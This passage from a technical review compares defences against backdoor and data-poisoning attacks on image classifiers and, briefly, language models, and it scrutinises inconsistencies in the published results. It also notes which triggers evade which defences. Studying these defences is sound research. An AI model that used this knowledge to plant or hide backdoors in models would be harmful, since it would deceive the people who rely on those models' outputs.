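These tests of rival methods were again run by researchers who have their own method, but the ZIP figures have some independent support. Ahlers and colleagues tested five of the same attacks on the same type of network, and their recovery rates differ from these by 7 to 18 points. Both groups found that ZIP recovers few pictures with a BadNets patch and does best against faint triggers.

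Rebuilding a picture can also damage its content, as ZIP's results on Blend show. About 29% of the triggered pictures got the target label, 31% got the correct label, and the other 40% got a different wrong label. ZIP had therefore often weakened the overlay without keeping the subject recognisable.

Switching off individual stages confirmed that each one handles a different kind of trigger. The diffusion stage alone reduced WaNet's success rate to 1.35% but left BadNets at 95.03%. The repainting stage alone recovered 90.67% of the BadNets pictures, compared with 84.73% for all three stages together. A defender who doesn't know the trigger, and so runs all three stages to protect against other kinds, therefore recovers about six percentage points fewer BadNets pictures than repainting alone would.

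Running the diffusion stage first reduced BadNets recovery to between 60% and 63%, because denoising blurs the sharp edges that make the patch detectable.

BDFirewall needs more clean data than the small dataset, representative of the task, that Li, Zhu and colleagues assume. In their main CIFAR-10 tests, they trained the purifying networks on CIFAR-10 itself. When they trained on CIFAR-100 instead, a similar collection with 100 other classes, clean accuracy and recovery each fell by about five points on average. They report that BDFirewall is up to 111 times faster than the best rival method, with the largest gains when it processes many pictures at once.

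REFINE, another defence from 2025, uses model reprogramming. It trains a transformation of the input and reassigns the suspect network's outputs to different classes, but leaves the network's weights unchanged. It doesn't try to restore the original picture, so a transformed picture of a cat need not look like a cat to a person. Ahlers and colleagues group REFINE with defences that require the defender to train an extra component.

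### Choosing between purification and MCCI

The two approaches suit defenders in different positions:

| Method | What the defender needs | Cost per picture | Triggers that cause trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShrinkPad | Nothing beyond the picture | 3 to 5 milliseconds | Overlays, and patches that moved around in training |
| Februus | The model's internals and a GAN | One heat map and one repainting | Scattered triggers |
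| BDMAE | Predicted labels and a public autoencoder | 47 predictions | Anything that covers the whole picture |
| ZIP | A public diffusion model | About 1.5 seconds | Patches and stripes |
| BDFirewall | Clean pictures to train its networks | Three networks and 20 denoising steps | Overlays, to a lesser extent |
| MCCI | Control of training and one clean picture | Same as an ordinary classifier | Smooth triggers, and ISSBA on larger pictures |

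Neither Ahlers and colleagues nor Li, Zhu and colleagues include MCCI in their tests, so any comparison of accuracy has to use figures from separate papers. The closest match is MCCI trained with random crops and flips on CIFAR-10, because the undefended models in the BDFirewall tests have similar clean accuracy. MCCI then recovered 91% to 93% of the labels for BadNets, Blend, WaNet and ISSBA. BDFirewall matched that only for ISSBA and was 17 points behind for Blend. (As with FIRE, the rates aren't directly comparable with MCCI's, because the BDFirewall tests evidently leave out pictures from the target class.)

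BDFirewall did much better on the triggers that MCCI handles poorly. It recovered 79.26% of the pictures with a smooth trigger, compared with 10% for MCCI, although the triggers in the two papers may differ somewhat. On the ten-class ImageNet subset, it recovered 79.05% of the ISSBA pictures, compared with 28% to 38% for MCCI.

Both differences make sense. A purifier doesn't depend on which branch of a network learned the trigger, so a smooth trigger has no special advantage against it. But a purifier has to estimate what the trigger covered or distorted, and an overlay distorts the whole image. MCCI avoids errors from that estimate because it gives the classifier the original pixels.

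A defender who trains her own model can use MCCI, which takes less compute to run than purification and is usually more accurate. If she rents the classifier instead, purification is the only one of the two she can use.

### Rewriting a text

A defender can purify text by rewriting it. FABE, a defence for language models published in 2024, has a second language model rewrite the input without changing its meaning. A paraphrase will probably drop a trigger that is a rare word, but it removes a trigger that is a particular sentence structure only if it changes that structure.

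FABE justifies this with front-door adjustment, a causal method for unmeasured confounders. In the standard example, an unknown gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. One can't adjust for the gene, but smoking leaves tar in the lungs. If smoking causes cancer only through tar, and the gene doesn't affect tar directly, one can estimate the effect of smoking on tar and the effect of tar on cancer separately, then combine them.

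Let $X$ be the cause, $Z$ the intermediate step and $Y$ the outcome. The method requires that

- all of the effect of $X$ on $Y$ passes through $Z$,
- no common cause links $X$ and $Z$, and
- the only non-causal routes between $Z$ and $Y$ run through $X$.

Under these conditions, the probability of $z$ after setting $X$ to $x$ is simply $P(z \mid x)$. The effect of $Z$ on $Y$ follows from ordinary adjustment for $X$, which blocks the route through the gene. Together they give

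$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\sum_{x'} P(y \mid x', z)\,P(x')$$

In the text version, $x$ is the suspicious input, $z$ is the rewrite, and the attack takes the place of the gene. Producing a rewrite corresponds to drawing $z$ from $P(z \mid x)$. The inner sum is harder to match because it requires the label probabilities given both the rewrite and each possible original text $x'$, weighted by $P(x')$. A classifier that reads only the rewrite gives $P(y \mid z)$, which weights the originals by $P(x' \mid z)$ instead. The two agree if the label doesn't depend on the original once the rewrite is known, but in poisoned data it does, because the trigger in the original determines the label.

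The conditions don't fit the poisoned data either. If $Y$ is the label in the dataset, somebody assigned it to the original text before the rewrite was made, so none of the text's effect on $Y$ passes through the rewrite. If $Y$ is the trained model's output for the rewrite, the input affects $Y$ only through the rewrite, but there is no confounding to remove, as with BBCaL's causal graph.

Even if the conditions held, the formula would give only the interventional prediction, which can still favour the target label. Rewriting a text can be a good defence, but it works because it removes the trigger before the model receives the text, just as purifying a picture does.

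## Retraining or repairing the model

MCCI lets one branch of the network learn the trigger and then feeds that branch a harmless input. A defender could instead aim for a model with no working backdoor, whose ordinary prediction for a cat image with the trigger patch is already "cat". The defender can try to prevent the backdoor while training on the poisoned data, or try to remove it from a finished model.

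Either way, she has no patched cat labelled "cat" in the training set, the same gap that limits MCCI. Some defences only prevent or undo the link between the patch and "ship", and rely on the network to recognise the rest of the picture. Others build substitutes for the missing examples.

### Training on poisoned data without keeping the trigger

Hu and colleagues compared MCCI with four defences that, like MCCI, start from a poisoned dataset and full control of training.

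ABL, short for anti-backdoor learning, exploits the speed with which networks learn triggers:

1. Train for about 20 epochs with the modified loss $\operatorname{sign}(\ell - 0.5)\cdot\ell$, where $\ell$ is the usual loss for a picture. Once $\ell$ falls below 0.5, the sign flips and training pushes it back up. Clean pictures hover around 0.5, while the network learns poisoned ones so fast that their loss drops well below it.
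2. Set aside the pictures with the lowest loss as suspects.
3. Continue training on the rest.
4. Adjust the weights so that the loss on the suspects' labels rises.

The last step teaches the network only that a patched cat is not a ship, so the answer "cat" has to come from what the network learned from other pictures. On CIFAR-10, ABL recovered between 77% and 85% of the original labels for five of the six attacks, but only 64% for the clean-label attack (LC). The suspected images in LC really do show ships, so unlearning their labels probably damages what the network has learned about ships. Clean accuracy was also only 69% under LC, compared with at least 81% under the other attacks.

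DBD first trains all but the final layers of the network without labels, using SimCLR, which gives two randomly altered copies of the same picture similar embeddings and different pictures different ones. A patched cat should then end up near other cats, because this training doesn't link the patch to the label "ship". Next, DBD freezes these layers and trains only the final ones on the labels. A patched cat labelled "ship" now looks like a mistake, so DBD deletes the least credible labels and trains the whole network again on all the pictures, using the remaining labels.

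The stage without labels is expensive. Zhang and colleagues put its overhead at about four times. It can also fail, because a trigger is a visual feature like any other. Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue, in *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game*, found that DBD breaks down when the first stage already groups the poisoned pictures together, as happens with some attacks that draw a different trigger for each picture. (This is not the Liu who defended text classifiers with a product of experts.)

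ASD sorts the training images into a trusted and an untrusted pool and keeps re-sorting them during training. It sorts by loss at first, and later also by how each image's loss changes after a trial round of training. It discards the labels of images in the untrusted pool and trains the network on its own predictions for them. If the early predictions for triggered images are wrong, training reinforces them. That may be why ASD can suppress the target label and still miss the original one, as it did with ISSBA. It also did so with TUAP on CIFAR-10, where the attack success rate was 2.03% and the recovery rate was 28.26%.

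CBD trains two networks. The first, $f_B$, trains on the poisoned data for only about five epochs, long enough to learn the trigger but not much else. The second, $f_C$, is the one the defender keeps. It trains on the same data, with each picture weighted by

$$w(x) = \frac{\ell(f_B(x), y)}{\ell(f_B(x), y) + \ell(f_C(x), y)}$$

Suppose a patched cat picture labelled "ship" has a loss of 0.02 under $f_B$ and 2 under $f_C$. The picture's weight is about 0.01, so $f_C$ learns almost nothing from it. A clean cat picture with losses of 1.5 and 0.5 has a weight of 0.75. MCCI gets a similar effect without explicit weights, because the gradient for a poisoned picture shrinks once the indicator branch accounts for its label.

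CBD also penalises information shared between the two networks' embeddings. A third network is trained to distinguish pairs of embeddings that belong to the same picture from randomly shuffled pairs, while $f_C$ is trained to make the two kinds of pair indistinguishable. If $f_C$ succeeds, its embedding contains no information about what $f_B$ has learned. The defence still depends on $f_B$ learning the trigger in those few epochs.

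In their own tests on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 99.65% to 1.60%. Clean accuracy was 87.00%, about two percentage points below that of a network trained on clean data. They did not measure recovery.

### A defensive trigger on every picture

NAB, the method of Liu and colleagues, adds a backdoor of its own, which the defender controls:

1. Use an existing detector, such as ABL's isolation stage, to pick out the 5% of training pictures that look most suspicious.
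2. Have another tool guess the true label of each. It can be a classifier trained on a small set of checked pictures.
3. Where the guess differs from the label in the dataset, replace the label with the guess and paint a small stamp, 2 by 2 pixels, into the upper left corner.
4. Train an ordinary classifier on the resulting dataset.
5. At prediction time, put the stamp on every picture.

In the training data, patched cats are now labelled "cat" if they also have the stamp. A network that fits these data learns to ignore the patch when the stamp is present.

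MCCI's clean spectrum and NAB's stamp are both fixed signals that accompany every test picture, but the two methods differ in which combinations the network learns from. MCCI's training data never combines a patched cat with the sign of no attack, so success depends on how the network extrapolates. NAB's training data does include patched cats with a stamp, but stamped clean pictures appear only when the detector makes a mistake. This is much better for the defender, because she can stamp a few clean pictures and measure the accuracy. She can't test MCCI's missing combination this way if she doesn't know the trigger.

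The price is the two extra tools. Hu and colleagues argue that their setting rules NAB out for this reason, but they tested it on three attacks anyway, and it recovered more labels than MCCI on all three:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | NAB, ASR / ARR (%) | MCCI with average spectrum, ASR / ARR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.42 / 87.20 | 0.50 / 85.64 |
| Blend | 11.10 / 84.84 | 1.94 / 80.05 |
| WaNet | 1.43 / 86.39 | 15.54 / 75.98 |

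NAB did worse in the tests that Liu and colleagues ran. It recovered 72.10% of the labels for BadNets, 72.47% for Blend and 79.51% for WaNet. ABL recovered far more on the first two (91.69% and 89.64%), but only about two points more on WaNet (81.48%). They attribute NAB's results to the network learning the guessed labels, including the wrong ones. When they varied the accuracy of the guesses, recovery depended mainly on that accuracy. The better result in the MCCI paper therefore probably reflects a better label predictor, though Hu and colleagues don't specify which one they used. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the predictor trained on checked pictures was right for only 39% to 47% of the suspects, so good recovery is unlikely there.

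The detector can miss some poisoned pictures, but not too many. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned by BadNets, flagging only 1% of the training set left an attack success rate of 62%, while flagging 5% reduced it to about 1%. NAB usually needs correct guesses of the true labels, but against clean-label attacks it works only because some guesses are wrong. The poisoned pictures in these attacks are already labeled correctly, so a correct guess of "ship" matches the dataset's label and the picture gets no stamp.

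A defender can also classify each picture twice, with and without the stamp, and reject it if the answers differ. MCCI's indicator branch would allow the same kind of check, but only NAB reports results for it. Across five attacks, NAB's filter rejected 94.37% of triggered pictures and 3.39% of clean ones. If rejections count as successes, NAB handled 99.39% of triggered pictures correctly. The filter makes up for NAB's mediocre recovery rate where refusing a picture is acceptable.

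### Recovery rates side by side

The MCCI paper is the main source for comparing recovery across methods that train on poisoned data. The table gives the average recovery rate in each of its test series, recomputed from the individual results:

| Method | CIFAR-10, six attacks (%) | CIFAR-10 with crops and flips, four attacks (%) | GTSRB, four attacks (%) | ImageNet subset, six attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
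| MCCI, average spectrum | 81.2 | 92.0 | 93.8 | 58.6 |
| MCCI, single picture | 81.4 | not tested | not tested | 63.0 |
| ABL | 78.9 | 82.1 | 56.0 | 43.1 |
| DBD | 78.7 | 86.3 | 44.7 | 59.0 |
| ASD | 63.1 | 74.0 | 73.4 | 48.8 |
| CBD | 48.0 | 65.0 | 73.1 | 36.2 |

On CIFAR-10 without random crops and flips, MCCI leads ABL and DBD by less than three points, and the lead depends on the choice of attacks. Over BadNets, Blend, WaNet and ISSBA alone, ABL averages 82.1%, DBD 81.5%, and MCCI 80.2% with the average spectrum or 80.8% with a single picture. Adding random crops and flips puts MCCI ahead of ABL, because MCCI's average on these four attacks rises by almost 12 points and ABL's does not change. Most people who train an image classifier use such augmentations, so the results with them are more relevant.

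MCCI's advantage on CIFAR-10 is clearer in the worst cases. Without crops and flips, its lowest recovery rate for any attack was 76% with the average spectrum and 78% with a single picture. The lowest was about 63% for both ABL and DBD, and between 12% and 13% for ASD and CBD. A defender can't choose the attack, so the worst case matters more to her than a difference of two or three points in the average.

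On ImageNet, the averages that Hu and colleagues print for the two versions of MCCI are about seven and four points higher than the averages calculated from their own rows. With the recalculated averages, MCCI with the average spectrum ranks just behind DBD. The printed recovery averages for the other four methods match the rows.

A single wrong entry could account for the discrepancy. With the average spectrum, the six recovery rates add up to about 40 points too few. Adding 40 points to the rate for BadNets, Blend, WaNet, LC or TUAP would push it above 100%, so if only one entry is wrong, it must be ISSBA's. The correct rate would then be about 68% instead of 28.16%. By the same reasoning, ISSBA's rate with a single picture would be about 64% instead of 38.32%. Both corrected rates would be close to MCCI's clean accuracy of 70%, just as ISSBA's recovery rates are close to clean accuracy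 on the other two datasets.

MCCI's failure against ISSBA on the ImageNet subset, the most striking in the main results, may therefore be a misprint, or the entries may be right and the averages left over from an earlier draft. MCCI leads DBD by six to eight points on this dataset if the entries are misprinted, and the two are roughly level if the averages are out of date. Only the original results or a new run could show which is correct.

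The tables also have smaller problems. ASD's average clean accuracy on the ImageNet subset is printed as 62.62%, but its rows average 69.3%. On GTSRB, the attack success rate for Blend against DBD is printed as 1.00%, which is probably meant to be 100% because the recovery rate is 0.00%. ABL and CBD also have the same recovery rate for ISSBA to two decimal places, and ABL's attack success and recovery rates for Blend are nearly identical to CBD's for WaNet. Some of these figures may be in the wrong cells, so MCCI's large lead on GTSRB is less certain than it looks.

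### Repairing a finished model

Someone who downloads a classifier can't use any of the methods above unless she also has the training data. The simplest repair is fine-tuning on a small set of clean pictures.

Fine-tuning alone is unreliable. Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, tested it alongside their own method, PGBD. The attacker had poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, and the defender had a small clean subset, around 5% of the training data:

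| Attack | ASR, no defence (%) | ASR, fine-tuning (%) | ASR, PGBD (%) | CA, no defence / PGBD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 88.93 | 8.43 | 0.82 | 92.34 / 90.66 |
| WaNet | 97.60 | 18.37 | 2.36 | 89.98 / 88.54 |
| InputAware | 91.01 | 84.44 | 2.68 | 90.49 / 89.43 |
| SIG | 89.04 | 83.87 | 0.31 | 92.90 / 87.18 |
| Blend | 92.94 | 92.40 | 4.87 | 93.06 / 86.11 |
| Trojan | 100.00 | 99.92 | 6.76 | 93.00 / 83.60 |

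Fine-tuning on clean pictures is unlikely to change the weights that respond to the trigger much, because those pictures never contain it. It is therefore risky to generalise from the case where fine-tuning on 25 pictures made MCCI work against a smooth trigger.

PGBD gives those weights a reason to change. It computes a prototype for each class, which is the average activation of its clean pictures in a late layer. If $P_c$ is the prototype for "cat" and $P_t$ the one for "ship", then $P_t - P_c$ is roughly the direction in which a trigger moves a cat. For a clean cat with activations $a$, the extra loss is the cosine of the angle between this direction and the cat's displacement from its own prototype:

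$$L_s = \cos\big(a - P_c,\; P_t - P_c\big)$$

The fine-tuning loss is the usual classification loss plus $10\,L_s$. Suppose the cat prototype is at (4, 1) and the ship prototype is at (1, 7). A cat at (3, 4) is displaced from the cat prototype by (−1, 3), which points almost exactly towards the ship prototype. The cosine between this displacement and the cat-to-ship direction is 0.99, so training strongly penalizes the features that moved the cat there.

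To use PGBD, the defender needs to know the target class, which she can estimate with an older tool, Neural Cleanse. A variant treats each class in turn as the target, so it doesn't need this estimate. The variant was nearly as effective as the original, and it also handled an attack that gives each class a different target label.

Amula and colleagues also tested PGBD on photographs of celebrities with natural-looking triggers, which are harder for defences that rely on triggers looking artificial. When the trigger was a pair of sunglasses, PGBD cut the attack's success rate from 86.19% to 4.97%, but clean accuracy fell from 93.33% to 71.67%. Some of that loss may be unavoidable when the trigger is something people really wear. With a digitally added tattoo as the trigger, the attack's success rate fell from 72.10% to 2.40% and clean accuracy rose by eight percentage points.

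Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, estimate the trigger's shift more directly. This is the shift in hidden numbers that FIRE subtracts at prediction time. They work at the last layer before the class scores and ask how small a single shift could be and still send every clean picture to class $k$:

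$$s_k = \arg\min_s \tfrac12\|s\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k - w_j)^\top(\hat x_i + s) \ge 0 \;\text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j \ne k$$

Here $\hat x_i$ is the hidden list for picture $i$, and $w_j$ contains the final layer's weights for class $j$. Each rival class needs only one constraint, set by the picture that is hardest to move, so a ten-class problem has nine constraints and a standard solver can handle it.

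The three clean cats in the FIRE example were at (5, 1), (4, 2) and (3, 0), and the network classified an input as "ship" if the second number was larger. The first cat needs the largest shift to reach the boundary, because its numbers differ the most, by 4. The shortest shift that makes them equal is (−2, 2), which puts the first cat on the boundary and moves the other two across it.

The defender computes such a shift for every class. A backdoor makes it easy to move pictures into the target class, so a class with an unusually short shift is probably the target. She then fine-tunes the model on correctly labelled clean pictures, with and without this shift added to their hidden lists. A cat with the shift added stands in for a patched cat labelled "cat", which the poisoned data lack.

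The stand-in is better the more closely the shortest shift resembles the real one. On a backdoored ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Iwahana and colleagues found the two strongly correlated. But a trigger need not produce the shortest shift. In the FIRE example, the real average shift was (−1, 6), more than twice as long as the shortest shift, (−2, 2), and in a somewhat different direction. A model that withstands the short shift could still fail under the long one. Even so, in Iwahana and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet, the repair removed backdoors more reliably than earlier methods did.

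Both of these repairs need clean pictures. Guan, Liang and He, in *Backdoor Defense via Test-Time Detecting and Repairing*, use the attacker's own test pictures instead. The defender collects 100 incoming pictures without labels, some of which have the trigger, and proceeds as follows:

1. For each picture, switch off neurons that it activates strongly but that contribute little to the model's predictions in general, and count how many predictions in the batch change. If the picture has the trigger, this tends to disable the backdoor, so the predictions for other triggered pictures change too.
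2. Treat the six pictures with the highest counts as triggered.
3. Estimate how much each neuron contributes to the target label on these six, and how much it contributes to the predictions for the whole batch. The measure is the Shapley value, the average change when one removes the neuron, taken over many random orders of removal.
4. Permanently switch off the neurons that matter a lot for the target label and little for everything else.

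With ten triggered pictures in the batch, this lowered the average success rate of seven attacks on CIFAR-10 from 88.18% to 2.32%, and clean accuracy from 92.31% to 89.67%. The choice of pictures mattered a lot, because the success rate was still 65.23% when Guan and colleagues picked them at random. When only 1% of incoming pictures had a trigger, the defender had to pool 20 batches, and the success rate rose to 5.70% while clean accuracy fell to 84.50%. The method also doesn't protect anyone attacked before the defender has collected enough pictures.

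Neither Guan and colleagues nor Amula and colleagues report recovery rates. Switching off neurons stops the overlay from triggering "ship" but does not teach the network to recognise a cat under it, so a low attack success rate does not show which class the model predicts instead.

In an older repair, neural attention distillation (NAD), the defender fine-tunes one copy of the model and uses it as a teacher for another. Liu and colleagues tested NAD on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training data as clean pictures. For four of their five attacks, it recovered between 85% and 88% of the original labels, within about four points of its clean accuracy. For the fifth, InputAware, it recovered only 66.75%, with a clean accuracy of 89.11%. Repair can restore original labels as well as suppress the target, at least for some triggers.

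### The same defence in different hands

Several of these papers test the same defences against the same attacks on CIFAR-10, which shows how far the published figures depend on the set-up. The table gives attack success rates in percent:

| Defence and attack | Zhang and colleagues | Hu and colleagues, no crops or flips | Hu and colleagues, with crops and flips | Liu and colleagues | Guan and colleagues |
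|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBD, Blend | 1.96 | 97.04 | 5.62 | – | – |
| CBD, WaNet | 4.24 | 60.27 | 29.67 | – | – |
| ABL, Blend | 14.60 | 1.69 | 7.15 | 1.62 | – |
| ABL, WaNet | 22.24 | 0.48 | 1.41 | 9.11 | – |
| DBD, Blend | 5.12 | 2.70 | 7.49 | 1.87 | 8.04 |
| DBD, WaNet | 5.86 | 4.10 | 0.25 | 1.04 | 6.61 |

CBD either stops Blend almost completely or does nothing against it, depending on the experiment. Augmentation accounts for much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues, who designed CBD, trained with random crops, flips and blanked-out squares, while the main MCCI comparison used none of these. But augmentation can also hurt CBD. Adding crops and flips raised ISSBA's success rate against it from 13.99% to 91.02%. Tuning may also matter, since Zhang and colleagues chose the length of $f_B$'s training by cross-validation and Hu and colleagues kept it at five epochs. Whether $f_B$ learns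 the trigger depends on those few epochs, so CBD could well be sensitive to small changes in training.

DBD's success rates vary less, but its clean accuracy differs between studies. It averaged 92% in tests by Liu and colleagues and 76% in tests by Guan and colleagues, although both used 18-layer residual networks. On Tiny-ImageNet, Guan and colleagues found that DBD left the average attack success rate at 99.18%.

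Recovery rates vary in the same way. Against Blend, ABL recovered 77.01% of the labels in the main MCCI comparison, 68.83% with crops and flips, and 89.64% in the tests by Liu and colleagues. This spread of about 21 points for the same defence, attack and dataset is many times larger than MCCI's average lead over ABL and DBD in the main CIFAR-10 tests.

Researchers also have more reason to tune their own new method than to tune its rivals. ABL looks weak against WaNet in the CBD paper and strong in the MCCI paper, and each paper reports the best average results for its own method. Hu and colleagues deserve some credit for publishing the NAB figures, which are unfavorable to their method.

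Larger and more consistent differences are safer to rely on. ASD recovered less than 25% of the labels under ISSBA in all four settings that Hu and colleagues tried, so a small change in training is unlikely to explain that failure. The MCCI figures in these comparisons all come from Hu and colleagues, so there is no way to tell how much they would vary if another group ran the experiments.
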